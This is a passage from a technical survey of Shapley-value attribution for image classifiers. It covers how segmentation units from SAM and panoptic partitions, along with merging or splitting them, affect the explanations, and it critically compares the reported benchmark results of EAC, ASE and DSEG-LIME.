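The last step compares the rectangular boxes around the masks, not the masks themselves. As Rashid and colleagues explain, this leaves many overlapping pixels and no record of which mask is part of which. Suppose the cow's box measures 200 by 120 pixels and the box around its head measures 60 by 60. The Jaccard index of the two boxes is 3,600/24,000, or 0.15. The default threshold is 0.7, so the software keeps both masks even though the cow's mask contains the whole head.

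Comparing boxes can also create gaps. If a cow stands behind a gate of about its own size, their boxes nearly coincide, and the software may delete one of the masks even though the masks share no pixels. Gaps also arise where no point yields a good enough mask. A field of grass may therefore have its own mask in one photograph but not in another.

Later versions do not clearly solve either problem. Meta adapted SAM 2's mask generator from the original, and it still uses box-based suppression. SAM 3 accepts words as prompts, so a user can ask for "grass" directly. *ConceptSeg-R1* (2026) describes this as segmentation from an open vocabulary of concepts instead of fixed labels. But a list of words does not guarantee a partition, because the prompts "cow" and "animal" refer to the same pixels, and a region that nobody names gets no mask.

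### How Explain Any Concept works

EAC computes Shapley values for SAM's masks. Sun and colleagues write that SAM serves to "partition an input image into a set of visual concepts", but its masks can overlap and leave gaps. The method has three stages:

1. SAM produces $n$ masks for the image.
2. The program hides random sets of masks, runs the classifier on the altered copies and trains a small *surrogate* model to predict the classifier's output from the list of visible masks.
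3. It estimates Shapley values by sampling coalitions and running the surrogate on them. The explanation is the set of masks with the largest total value, which means every mask with a positive value.

The surrogate makes the third stage affordable. With the 50,000 samples that Sun and colleagues used, the original network needed more than 24 hours for one image, whereas the surrogate took about four minutes. It is trained afresh for each image and has the form

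$$f'(b) = f_{\text{fc}}(h(b))$$

where $b$ is a list of ones and zeros for visible and hidden masks. The function $h$ replaces most of the network: it turns the list into the kind of features that the classifier's last layer expects. That layer, $f_{\text{fc}}$, comes from the original classifier and does not change during training.

Sun and colleagues say that LIME's linear model is too simple to imitate a neural network. However, $h$ is a single linear layer, as Zaval and Ozer (2024) point out in *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model*. The classifier's last layer is linear too, apart from the final conversion of raw scores into probabilities. Before that conversion, the surrogate's score for class $c$ is therefore a sum with one term per visible mask:

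$$z_c(b) = a_c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ci}\, b_i$$

This form cannot represent some simple combinations. In the picture of a fence and grass, for example, either one raises the score for "cow" from 0.05 to 0.25, and both together raise it no further. With only two classes, a surrogate that gives the correct scores for the blank canvas, the fence alone and the grass alone must give the full picture 0.68 instead of 0.25. Training would spread this error over the four copies but could not remove it.

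Zaval and Ozer added a second trainable layer to the surrogate, with a nonlinear function between the two layers. With the best of the three functions they tried, the insertion score on ImageNet rose from 84.0 to 85.6 and the deletion score fell from 23.6 to 22.1, both small improvements. Another of the three did slightly worse than the original surrogate.

### How well Explain Any Concept did

Sun and colleagues compared EAC with other methods on ResNet-50, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO. The other methods in the table scored superpixels. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the image and a baseline back through the network. Insertion and deletion scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher insertion score or a lower deletion score is better.

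| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 25.3 | 79.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 25.3 | 78.2 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 26.6 | 54.6 | 20.1 |

EAC leads on all four measures. The paper's text names DeepLIFT as the second-best method on insertion, but LIME is second in its reported scores, which reduces EAC's lead on ImageNet from 8.2 points to 6.8. On deletion, EAC leads the next-best method by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on COCO. The paper also reports an ImageNet deletion score of 12.5 for EAC in a separate test of the surrogate, compared with 23.8 in the table, and does not explain the difference. Zaval and Ozer reran the original method and got 84.0 on insertion and 23.6 on deletion, which supports the scores in the table.

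These results do not isolate the effect of the masks, because EAC differs from LIME and DeepLIFT in both its units and how it computes scores. Like EAC, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, but by a different procedure. A closer comparison is with *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, in which Hasić estimated Shapley values for superpixels by random sampling. With Quickshift superpixels on ResNet-50, this method had an insertion score of 82.3 and a deletion score of 24.2, almost the same as EAC's. The match could be a coincidence, because the two tests may have used different images or network weights. But it suggests that much of EAC's lead over KernelSHAP comes from how EAC estimates Shapley values, not from the masks.

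Sun and colleagues also tested whether people preferred the explanations. They recruited six graduate students in relevant fields and chose 200 images, half from each dataset. For each image, three of the students saw eight explanations in random order and picked the most understandable one. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and EAC won 137 of these, or 74.5%. DeepLIFT came second with 13, or about 7%. (The paper reports seven images for the runner-up, which is the COCO count alone.)

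The preference is clear, though it comes from a small group, and it concerns only readability, because the students had no way of knowing what the classifier had used. In one example, Sun and colleagues say that EAC "correctly highlights" a train where other methods pick out scattered pixels or fragments. A neat cut-out of a train is easier to understand, but it would look just as good if the classifier had recognised the rails instead.

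Rashid and colleagues raise the related objection that EAC computes its values once, on the masks SAM supplies, so it cannot recover evidence that the segmentation missed. The EAC paper does not make clear whether pixels outside every mask stay visible, and the README that Sun and colleagues published with their code does not mention this.

### Adding the missing pixels

*Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation* (Hasic and Krivic, 2025) presents Any Segment Explanation (ASE), which collects masks from both SAM and SAM 2 and groups the pixels those masks leave uncovered into a residual unit. ASE scores units without a surrogate model. Each unit's score is the rise in the classifier's output when the unit is added to a blank baseline, plus the fall when it is removed from the full image.

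For the cow on grass, this gives the cow 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.25 and the grass 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, twice their Shapley values. With more than two units, ASE scores are generally not proportional to Shapley values, because ASE only measures the effect of adding each unit to an empty image and removing it from a complete one. This takes two altered copies of the image per unit.

On ResNet-50, Hasić reports an insertion score of 91.1 for ASE against 83.4 for EAC, and a deletion score of 9.0 against 23.8. ASE took 1.6 seconds per image and EAC took 60. Hasić writes that ASE did better on every network and both measures, but on MobileNet-v2 its deletion score was worse, at 6.6 against EAC's 6.0. It is unclear how much the residual contributed to the gains, since ASE also changed the source of the masks and the scoring rule. The scoring rule may also suit the test, because it ranks units by the change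 each one causes when revealed first or removed first, and the first step has a large effect on the insertion and deletion curves.

### When only the objects matter

Some users do not need a score for the background. If a photograph contains a cow and a horse, a developer may only want to know which animal led the classifier to answer "cow". Similarly, if a classifier inspects items on a conveyor belt that looks the same in every picture, the belt cannot by itself explain why the classifier rejects one item and accepts the next. In both cases the user is asking about objects against a fixed background, so scores for the objects alone answer the question.

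Some evaluations treat the object as the right answer in general. Rashid and colleagues score attribution maps partly by their overlap with a hand-drawn mask of the object. When they explained a Swin transformer, they faulted rival methods for attributing a lot of importance to the background. They accept that a classifier may rely on weak correlations instead of the object, but argue that this does not bias the comparison because every method faces the same conditions. The argument fails if the methods differ in how much background evidence they reveal. When a classifier does use the grass, a map that shows the grass will score worse on overlap than one that misses it. Rashid and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment by replacing the network with a formula that outputs the visible share of the object's pixels, so the background has no effect.

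Nagarajan and colleagues offer a more careful reason to discount context. They define a *contextual distractor* as a region $D$ that lowers the class score when added to the rest of the image:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus D) < 0$$

Such a region can still have a positive Shapley value if it helps when less of the image is visible. Suppose a picture shows a cow's head, its body and a fence, with these invented scores for "cow":

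| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Head or body alone | 0.1 |
| Fence alone | 0.3 |
| Fence with head or body | 0.4 |
| Head and body | 0.9 |
| Everything | 0.6 |

The fence raises the score by 0.3 if it appears first or second and lowers it by 0.3 if it appears last. Its Shapley value is the average over the three positions, 0.1, even though the complete cow scores higher without the fence.

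Nagarajan and colleagues propose the *least core*, another rule from cooperative game theory. It divides the total so that no coalition gets much less than it scores by itself. If $x_i$ is the share of unit $i$ and a blank image scores zero, the shares must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S$$

with $\varepsilon$, the largest permitted shortfall, as small as possible. In the example, the head and body together score 0.9 and the fence scores 0.3, which makes 1.2, but there is only 0.6 to divide. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is therefore 0.3. The head and body get 0.6 between them and the fence gets zero.

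In the regions that Nagarajan and colleagues selected, the least core also gave distractors less credit than Shapley values did. In units of the raw class score, the average credit for ResNet-50 was 1.26 with the least core and 2.34 with Shapley values. For ViT-B/16, the averages were 1.65 and 2.18. In randomly placed control regions, the least core gave slightly more credit than Shapley values, so it does not simply shrink every score. In one photograph of a stove with a fire, adding the fire when much of the stove was visible lowered the score for "stove" from 9.0 to 7.8. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least-core score was 0.85.

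This does not make the Shapley value wrong, because the fire does raise the score when little of the stove is visible, and a developer worried about partly hidden stoves would want to know that. The least core also has practical drawbacks. It has one constraint for every coalition, so programs have to sample the constraints, and many different divisions may satisfy them. In the cow example, the head could get anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

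The least core does not support leaving the background out either. Its units in these experiments are square patches that cover the whole image, and a distractor can be a foreground object or part of the scenery. The program has to hide the fence to detect that it lowers the score. If a mask of the cow is the only unit, the cow gets 0.3 when the fence stays visible and 0.9 when the fence stays hidden, and a reader can't tell from either number alone that the fence lowers the score.

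Object masks are unsuitable for checking whether a classifier relies on snow, pasture or rails, because they leave out the background. When a developer has a question about objects alone, the explanation should state which pixels belong to no mask, whether those pixels stay visible, and how the program treats overlapping masks. It should also report how much of the model's prediction the masks leave unexplained. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), which uses SAM to find concepts that people can recognise, similarly treats measuring how far a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a model's predictions as a key challenge.

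A basic version of this check takes only two more runs of the classifier per photograph. If the grass always stays visible, the program has already scored the full picture and the grass alone, so it only needs to score the cow alone and a blank canvas. Readers of the cow's score can then also see how much the grass adds with and without the cow.

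## Partitions that include both objects and background

To give the grass its own score, a developer needs a segmentation that outlines background as well as objects. *Semantic segmentation* does this by giving every pixel a category. *Panoptic segmentation* also separates individual objects, so each cow becomes its own region while the grass stays a single region.

### Categories and instance numbers

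Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, defined the format that most later work uses. Each pixel $i$ gets a pair

$$(l_i, z_i)$$

where $l_i$ is a category from a fixed list and $z_i$ is an instance number. Two "cow" pixels belong to the same cow only if their instance numbers match. For stuff the number has no meaning, and all pixels of one stuff category form a single region. A pixel can hold only one pair, so regions cannot overlap. Whoever builds the dataset decides which categories count as things and which as stuff.

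Suppose a photograph shows two cows on grass. The left-hand cow faces the camera and raises the score for "cow" by 0.6. The right-hand cow faces away and lowers the score by 0.1. The grass raises it by 0.3, and the effects are additive.

| Segmentation | Units | Scores | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Two cows | 0.6, −0.1 | 4 |
| Semantic | All cows, grass | 0.5, 0.3 | 4 |
| Panoptic | Two cows, grass | 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 | 8 |

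Instance segmentation leaves out the grass. Semantic segmentation includes it but merges the cows into one segment, which hides the negative effect of the right-hand cow. Panoptic segmentation shows the effects of the grass and each cow separately, but it requires twice as many runs of the classifier.

Separating instances is not always worth the extra computation. A herd of 20 cows on grass gives 21 panoptic units and about two million coalitions, compared with two units and four coalitions for semantic segmentation. If the developer only wants to know whether the classifier relies on cows or on pasture, the semantic units are enough. Crowded objects may not be labeled separately in the data anyway. Kirillov and colleagues note that annotators commonly give adjacent objects one group label when they cannot trace each one accurately.

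Background categories come from datasets such as *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016), which added 91 categories of stuff to the 164,000 photographs of COCO, where things were already outlined. Software divided each image into 1,000 superpixels, and annotators painted over these with categories such as snow rather than tracing the background by hand. The existing outlines of things, such as people and cows, stayed fixed. Stuff fills 69.1% of the labelled pixels, so with masks for things alone, more than two thirds of a typical COCO photograph would get no score.

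Much of that area could matter to a classifier. Caesar and colleagues found that snowboards in COCO are always surrounded by snow, so a network could learn to detect the snow instead. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) uses the same annotations to look for photographs of objects without their usual surroundings. According to the paper, stuff often, but not always, provides important contextual cues.

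### Void pixels

Panoptic segmentation does not quite guarantee a partition, because Kirillov and colleagues allow a *void* label for pixels that are ambiguous or belong to no listed category. They studied three datasets, whose annotations cover 97% of pixels in Cityscapes (street scenes from a car), 98% in Mapillary Vistas (also street scenes) and 89% in ADE20K (general scenes with 150 categories). In COCO-Stuff, 6% of pixels are unlabelled.

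These are averages over whole datasets, and an unusual object can leave a much larger area of void pixels in one photograph. For attribution, the program can make these pixels a unit, as it can with any other remainder.

A segmentation network can avoid void pixels by giving each pixel the most likely category on its list. An object whose category is not on the list then gets the label of something else. The wrong label does little harm if the outline is right, because the classifier's response to hiding those pixels does not depend on their label. It does more harm if the network merges the object with its neighbour. The standard measure of panoptic segmentation does not detect such mergers, because it ignores predictions wherever the human annotation is void.

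That measure, *panoptic quality*, is still useful for seeing how far two segmentations of the same photograph can differ. It matches regions from the two segmentations when their Jaccard index is above 0.5. For one category,

$$\text{PQ} = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched pairs}} J}{m + \tfrac{1}{2}u}$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard index of a matched pair, $m$ the number of matched pairs and $u$ the number of unmatched regions in either segmentation. Suppose one annotator outlines two adjoining cows of 6,000 and 4,000 pixels, and another outlines them as one animal of 10,000. The larger cow matches with an index of 0.6 and the smaller one has no match, so PQ is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, even though the annotators agree on the category of every pixel.

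Such disagreements are common. Kirillov and colleagues show a street scene in which one annotator marked a single car and another marked two. For ADE20K, one trained annotator labelled the same 64 images twice, six months apart. Averaged over categories, the panoptic quality between the two attempts was only 67.1%. It was 79.0% for the largest quarter of objects and 49.9% for the smallest. An image therefore has no single correct panoptic partition to compute scores for, and small objects' scores are the most likely to depend on who drew the outlines.

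### Adding parts

With a panoptic partition, a whole cow still gets only one score. *Part-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (De Geus, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) extends the format to $(l, p, z)$, where $p$ names a part such as a head or a leg. Each part belongs to its object's instance, so two cows have two separate heads. A program can merge the parts back into objects, or keep the parts of one object and leave the others whole. The segments don't overlap in either case.

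De Geus and colleagues made two datasets in this format. The one built on Cityscapes divides only people, riders, cars, trucks and buses into parts. A car's parts are its chassis, windows, wheels, lights and licence plate, so a developer could check whether a classifier recognises taxis by their plates. The other, built on the PASCAL photographs, has 194 kinds of part for 16 of its 20 thing categories. Neither dataset divides stuff, although the format allows it. The void label also applies to parts, so an object that is fully covered as a whole can have gaps once it is divided.

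### Turning overlapping masks into a partition

Segment Anything offers another route, since it outlines regions without a list of categories, but its raw masks overlap and leave gaps. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, turn them into units for LIME. Their method, DSEG-LIME, works as follows:

1. Segment Anything produces masks from a grid of 32 by 32 points.
2. The program drops every mask smaller than 500 pixels.
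3. It arranges the remaining masks in a tree by containment. For masks $A$ and $B$ it computes $|A \cap B| / |B|$, the share of $B$ that lies inside $A$. If the share is high enough, $B$ goes below $A$.
4. It keeps only the top level, the masks that no other mask contains.
5. It assigns each uncovered region to the nearest mask.
6. LIME hides random selections of the resulting units and fits its linear model as usual.

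Step 3 detects nesting that the mask generator's comparison of boxes misses. A cow's head lies entirely inside the cow's mask, so the share is 1, the head moves to the second level and the cow remains one unit. A user who wants more detail can run a second round, in which the program replaces the highest-scoring units with their children. The paper's text and pseudocode are inconsistent about whether the other top-level units stay in that round. If those units are dropped, step 5 would attach the entire background to parts of the cow.

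Masks smaller than the threshold in step 2 can't return in the second round. The cow's ear tag, with 256 pixels, is below that threshold, so its pixels always belong to a larger unit.

Containment doesn't resolve every overlap. For example, the masks of a cow and the gate in front of it may share a fifth of their pixels with neither inside the other, so both would stay at the top level. Knab and colleagues write that their final units do not overlap, but their steps include no rule for assigning shared pixels. Kirillov and colleagues give such a rule for merging the output of an instance segmenter with that of a semantic segmenter. Their procedure goes through the object masks from most to least confident and gives each mask only the pixels not already assigned. It discards a mask if too little of it remains. Stuff then fills the pixels not assigned to any object.

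This always removes the overlap, but the result depends on the order of the masks. With Segment Anything's masks, if the cow's mask came first, it would stay whole and the head's mask would be discarded. If the head's mask came first, the cow's mask would keep only the body. For COCO's panoptic annotations, the dataset's creators recorded which of two overlapping objects was in front, which is a better basis for assigning the shared pixels than a segmenter's confidence.

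### Where the gaps go

Step 5 of DSEG-LIME guarantees that the units cover the whole image, but it can attach background to an object. Suppose Segment Anything outlines the cow in the original photograph and finds no mask for the grass. The cow is then the nearest mask to all of the grass, so the program produces a single unit that covers the whole image and scores 0.90. If the sky has a mask too, the grass near the cow joins the cow and the grass near the horizon joins the sky. In both cases the scores account for the whole image, but a developer reading the labels would conclude that the classifier ignores pasture.

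Any Segment Explanation makes the gap a unit of its own, which keeps the grass's score separate from the cow's. Treating each connected gap as a separate unit also makes it less likely that one unit will combine unrelated things. Assigning pixels to the nearest mask makes sense for slivers a few pixels wide between two adjoining objects, since these plainly belong to one or the other, but it is hard to justify for a field.

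Knab and colleagues accept that filling gaps makes their units less distinct, but they say it improves the explanations. Their ablation varies the minimum mask size from 100 to 2,000 pixels and measures the number of units and the share of the image that is empty before filling. Higher thresholds gave fewer units and more empty space, and they chose 500 pixels as a balance between the two. The ablation does not compare explanations made with filling to those made without it or with a residual unit, so it does not test whether filling improves them.

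The method can also fail earlier, during segmentation. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC divided the image, so LIME could at least highlight part of it.

### How DSEG-LIME performed

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 97 photographs from ImageNet and COCO and three generated images. They ran LIME with each of five segmentation methods and adjusted the four conventional ones to produce about as many units as Segment Anything, which averaged 21 per image. This comparison isolates the effect of unit shape better than the tests of Explain Any Concept do, because the scoring method and the number of units stay roughly the same.

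Each explanation consisted of up to three units with scores well above the average. The *deletion check* counts the images whose predicted class changes when the program removes those units. The *preservation check* counts the images whose class stays the same when only those units remain. Higher is better for both. *Size* is the average share of the image that the explanation covers. The results below are for standard LIME on EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network.

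| Units | Deletion check | Preservation check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG | 72 | 77 | 0.17 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 |

The difference on deletion is large, even though DSEG's explanations were only slightly bigger than SLIC's. This is probably because three superpixels seldom cover a whole animal, so enough of it stays visible for the network to recognise, whereas one mask removes it all. The methods are close on preservation, where Watershed did best.

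The size of the advantage depends on the classifier. Knab and colleagues repeated the test on three other networks.

| Network | Deletion, DSEG | Deletion, SLIC | Preservation, DSEG | Preservation, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 77 | 74 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 37 | 27 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 46 | 43 |

On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, DSEG's lead on deletion shrank to three images. DSEG's explanations covered 4 to 5 percentage points more of the image than SLIC's on the three added networks, which could account for a lead that small.

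Another test removed units one at a time, from most to least important, until the prediction changed. It measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, where lower is better. On EfficientNetB4 with standard LIME, DSEG scored 1.12, worse than SLIC's 0.81. With three modified versions of LIME, DSEG scored between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC stayed at about 0.81. The paper does not explain why DSEG does so badly only with standard LIME.

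The second round of segmentation, which divides the most important objects into parts, lowered EfficientNetB4's results from 72 to 45 on the deletion check and from 77 to 63 on the preservation check. It can still be informative in some cases. For example, EfficientNetB4 classified a horse-zebra cross as a zebra. The first-level explanation was the entire animal, which explains little, but the second level narrowed it to the areas with zebra-like markings.

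Knab and colleagues also compared DSEG-LIME with Explain Any Concept on 50 images, using a ResNet. Explain Any Concept scored higher on both checks, with 38 against DSEG-LIME's 27 on deletion and 35 against 20 on preservation. Its explanations were also smaller, covering 0.11 of the image compared with 0.25. Both methods start from Segment Anything's masks, so how a method scores its units can matter as much as the units. Explain Any Concept took 327 seconds per image, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME, and it needs access to the classifier's internals.

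In the user study, 87 people recruited online rated explanations of 20 images on a scale from 1 to 5. DSEG averaged 4.16, followed by Felzenszwalb's method at 3.25 and SLIC at 3.01. DSEG was the top choice in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60%. As in the user study of Explain Any Concept, these ratings measure readability, not faithfulness.

### A test of panoptic units

In a further experiment, Knab and colleagues replaced Segment Anything with DETR, which can produce a panoptic segmentation. Of the experiments here, this is the closest to a direct test of panoptic units for explaining a classifier. On 50 images with EfficientNetB4 and standard LIME, the panoptic units passed the deletion check on 34 images and the preservation check on 43, compared with 21 and 37 for SLIC.

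But the panoptic explanations covered 34% of the image on average, compared with 15% for the SLIC explanations. Removing more of an image should change more predictions regardless of which pixels are removed, and keeping more should preserve more predictions. The experiment has no control that removes random regions of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the panoptic boundaries.

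In a separate run on the same 50 images, DSEG-LIME used masks from SAM 2, the successor to Segment Anything. It also passed the deletion check on 34 images, but its explanations covered only 0.16 of the image. DETR's units needed twice that area for the same result. Knab and colleagues judged DETR's segmentations to be generally worse than Segment Anything's and often unlike anything a person would recognise. A better panoptic segmenter might do better, but this test doesn't show by how much.

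### Scenes, where the background is the evidence

The photographs in these tests mostly have labels that name an object, which favours units shaped like objects. A scene classifier instead has labels such as "beach" or "kitchen", and Caesar and colleagues point out that the sand and the water define a beach more than the people and the volleyball do. *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019), which explains networks that recognise cities, similarly notes that a city's name does not match one dominant object, although researchers commonly assume that an image's label does. Nobody knows in advance which buildings or plants will identify the city.

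Semantic categories are natural units for this problem. López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Visualizing the Effect of Semantic Classes in the Attribution of Scene Recognition*, and Escudero-Viñolo, Bescós and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Characterizing a scene recognition model by identifying the effect of input features*. If $U_k$ is the set of all pixels with category $k$, the effect of removing that category is

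$$v(P) - v(P \setminus U_k)$$

Because the categories are the same in every photograph, a developer can average this effect over all the pictures of beaches to learn how much the classifier relies on sand in general. A developer can't do this with superpixels, since superpixel 17 in one image has nothing to do with superpixel 17 in another. With panoptic instances, the program must first merge them back into categories.

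As with any other unit, removing one category at a time misses evidence that another category can replace. If either sand or sea is enough for the model to predict "beach", both score zero because removing one leaves the other.

Some scene classifiers use a segmentation themselves. López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2019) built one that takes a semantic segmentation as a second input to guide its attention, partly because different kinds of scene can contain similar objects in similar arrangements. *EnTri* (2023) combines several models, one of which works from segmentation maps. To explain that model, EnTri relabels one segment of a map as background and measures how much the prediction score changes. The photograph stays the same, so relabeling a toilet, for example, measures the effect of the label "toilet" on that model and leaves out anything another model might have learned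 from the toilet's pixels.

Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, studied a classifier that predicts whether a street photograph comes from France, India or Japan. They used an attribution map to select segments and converted each to a slightly enlarged rectangle. Hiding these rectangles lowered accuracy more than hiding random rectangles of similar total area. The DETR experiment lacks this kind of control.

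Durrieu and colleagues also compared three segmenters. SAM 2 produced few segments and did poorly on deletion, which they attribute to its low coverage of the image. SAM 3, prompted with about 200 concepts from a guidebook for the game GeoGuessr, produced many more segments and did better. This fits the view that coverage matters, but it could also mean that hiding more of an image disrupts the prediction more. None of these sets of units was a partition, because the enlarged rectangles can overlap and include surroundings.

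### Very large background units

A stuff category has no instances, so a clear sky covering 40% of a photograph becomes one unit. Two patches of trees on either side of a road also become one unit, unless the program splits stuff into connected regions. Suppose a dataset's horse photographs have a source tag in the top corner, and a classifier has learned to rely on it. In a panoptic partition, the tag would usually belong to the sky. The sky would then get a high score for "horse", and the developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the weather.

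One remedy is to overlay a finer partition on the panoptic one and cut along the boundaries of both. If each partition covers the image without overlap, so do the resulting pieces. A superpixel that contains part of a cow's flank and part of a horse's muzzle would split in two, so their opposite effects could no longer cancel. The sky would divide into several regions, one of them containing the tag. Each superpixel that crosses one boundary adds one unit.

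Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid of this kind on CT scans in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*. The network they explained was itself a segmenter, which outlines lymph nodes and the spleen for radiotherapy, so the value function measures the quality of an outline instead of the score for a class. They divided the relevant part of each scan in three ways:

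- *Organs*: each organ that an automatic program outlined was one unit, about nine in all.
- *Regular cells*: a three-dimensional lattice cut the volume into several hundred cells of equal size, regardless of anatomy.
- *Hybrid*: the same lattice, with each cell divided wherever it crossed the boundary of an organ.

KernelSHAP estimated a score for each unit. The program then hid the units from most to least important, and again in reverse order, and measured the average gap between the two curves. A wide gap means the ranking separates important units from unimportant ones. The figures below are averages over eight scans, with each curve scaled to run from 1 when nothing is hidden to 0 when every unit is hidden.

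| What the value function measures | Organs | Regular cells | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the original outline | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Dice overlap with the original outline | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| False positives | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular cells did best on the first two measures and the hybrid on false positives, where it could show that different parts of one organ had opposite effects. Brioso and colleagues warn that comparing kinds of unit this way is "not entirely fair". Regular cells cover more of the scan and can contain the lymph nodes, and hiding the target easily spoils its outline.

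Scaling each curve to its own endpoints also conceals a gap in coverage. The organ and hybrid units leave out everything that is not an outlined organ, so neither is a partition of the scan. Dice overlap is 1 when nothing is hidden. Dividing the paper's unscaled results by its scaled ones implies that hiding every regular cell reduced the overlap to about zero, while hiding every organ or hybrid unit reduced it by only about 0.26 to 0.29. Most of what the network needed therefore lay outside those units. A hybrid for photographs should keep the background cells, and keeping them would have made this test fairer too.

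### Categories the classifier may not use

People chose the categories used in these segmentations. For COCO-Stuff, an expert picked categories that were frequent, mutually exclusive and about as specific as everyday words. Plants without their own category go into the residual category "vegetation-other". Walls have a separate category for each material, so a brick wall next to a concrete one makes two units, while a meadow of different grasses makes one. A classifier trained on other labels need not draw the same distinctions.

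A model may also use evidence that no single region contains. A network could recognise the seaside by the straight line between water and sky. Hiding either the sea or the sky removes that line, so only a score for the pair would reveal its effect. Brioso and colleagues concede that no partition can perfectly match a model's internal representation, and prefer anatomical boundaries because clinicians can read them.

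Segmentation errors affect background more than objects, at least in older results. Caesar and colleagues trained DeepLab V2, a semantic segmenter of the time, on COCO-Stuff and found an average Jaccard index of 43.6% for things but only 24.0% for stuff. Human labels are imperfect too. When three annotators labelled the same 30 images, any two agreed on 73.6% of the pixels on average. A segmenter is also trained on ordinary photographs, so it may fail on the unusual ones that a developer wants to explain, as Segment Anything did with the crab.

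Even a perfect outline can distort the measurement. When the program paints the cow grey and leaves the grass, the classifier may respond to the grey cow shape. The 0.25 that the grass scores by itself could therefore include some evidence from the missing cow. Hiding square patches or superpixels at random reveals less of the shape. Knab and colleagues suggest filling removed regions with a generative model, which could hide the outline.

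## How merging and splitting units changes the scores

Joining a cow's head and body into one mask, or cutting the sky into superpixels, changes the partition of the photograph. The Shapley values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ on either partition, but in general they do not agree region by region. For example, the score of the whole cow may differ from the head's score plus the body's.

In an invented example, a classifier's score for "cow" is 1 if at least two of the animal's head, body and legs are visible, and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the parts appear in, the second raises the score by 1. Each part is equally likely to come second, so each gets 1/3. A coarser segmentation merges the head and body. The merged unit raises the score from 0 to 1 whether it appears before or after the legs, so it gets 1 and the legs get 0. Someone who saw only the coarser map would conclude that the classifier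 ignores legs.

If the classifier needs all three parts, the last part to appear in each order gets the credit, so each part again scores 1/3. Merging two of the parts leaves two units, and each comes last in half of the orders. The merged unit therefore scores 1/2, although its parts scored 2/3 together.

| What the classifier needs | Head plus body, separate | Head and body merged | Legs before merger | Legs after merger |
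|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two parts | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three parts | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Economists call the loss in the second row the *joint-bargaining paradox*. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse negotiating as a bloc than alone. If three people must all consent to a deal, each has a veto, but two who form a bloc share one veto. *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) weights blocs by their size so that each member still counts. With weights of 2 and 1, the merged unit in the second row gets 2/3 again.

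This removes the paradox in convex games, where a player's effect never shrinks as more players join. The game in the first row is not convex, because the third part adds nothing once two are visible, and weighting leaves the merged unit's score at 1. Images also have no obvious measure of size. If size meant area, the grass that fills 70% of the original cow photograph would get 70% of the joint effect of cow and grass, a share unrelated to the classifier.

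Splitting a unit can also change the scores of other units. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 once 300 brown pixels are visible, and a photograph contains a cow's hide of 400 brown pixels and two patches of brown earth of 100 each. If the hide is one unit, it scores 1 and each patch of earth scores 0. If a segmentation algorithm splits the hide into two halves of 200, each half scores 1/3 and each patch of earth scores 1/6, because one half plus one patch is now enough to reach the threshold. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) analyses the same arithmetic in voting. In one of its examples, a dictator (a voter who can pass any motion alone) loses power by splitting into two voters.

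### When the totals agree

The size of the discrepancy depends on the joint effects in the classifier's score. Let $\Delta(Q)$ be the joint effect of a set of units $Q$, the part of $v(Q) - v(\varnothing)$ that remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller sets within $Q$. For the cow and the grass it was 0.15. The Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the units involved. If a group $G$ becomes one unit with Shapley value $\phi_G$, then

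$$\phi_G - \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \sum_{Q \cap G \neq \varnothing} \Delta(Q)\left(\frac{1}{|Q \setminus G| + 1} - \frac{|Q \cap G|}{|Q|}\right)$$

The first fraction is the merged unit's share of a joint effect, and the second is the combined share its members had before the merge. They are equal if $Q$ has only one member in the group or if $Q$ lies entirely inside the group. So merging changes the total only through joint effects that involve at least two of the merged units and at least one unit outside the group.

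An additive classifier has no joint effects, so the totals always agree. They also agree if units interact only in pairs. The ear tag on the shifted grid kept its total of 0.4 across four patches because the tag's pixels interacted only with each other.

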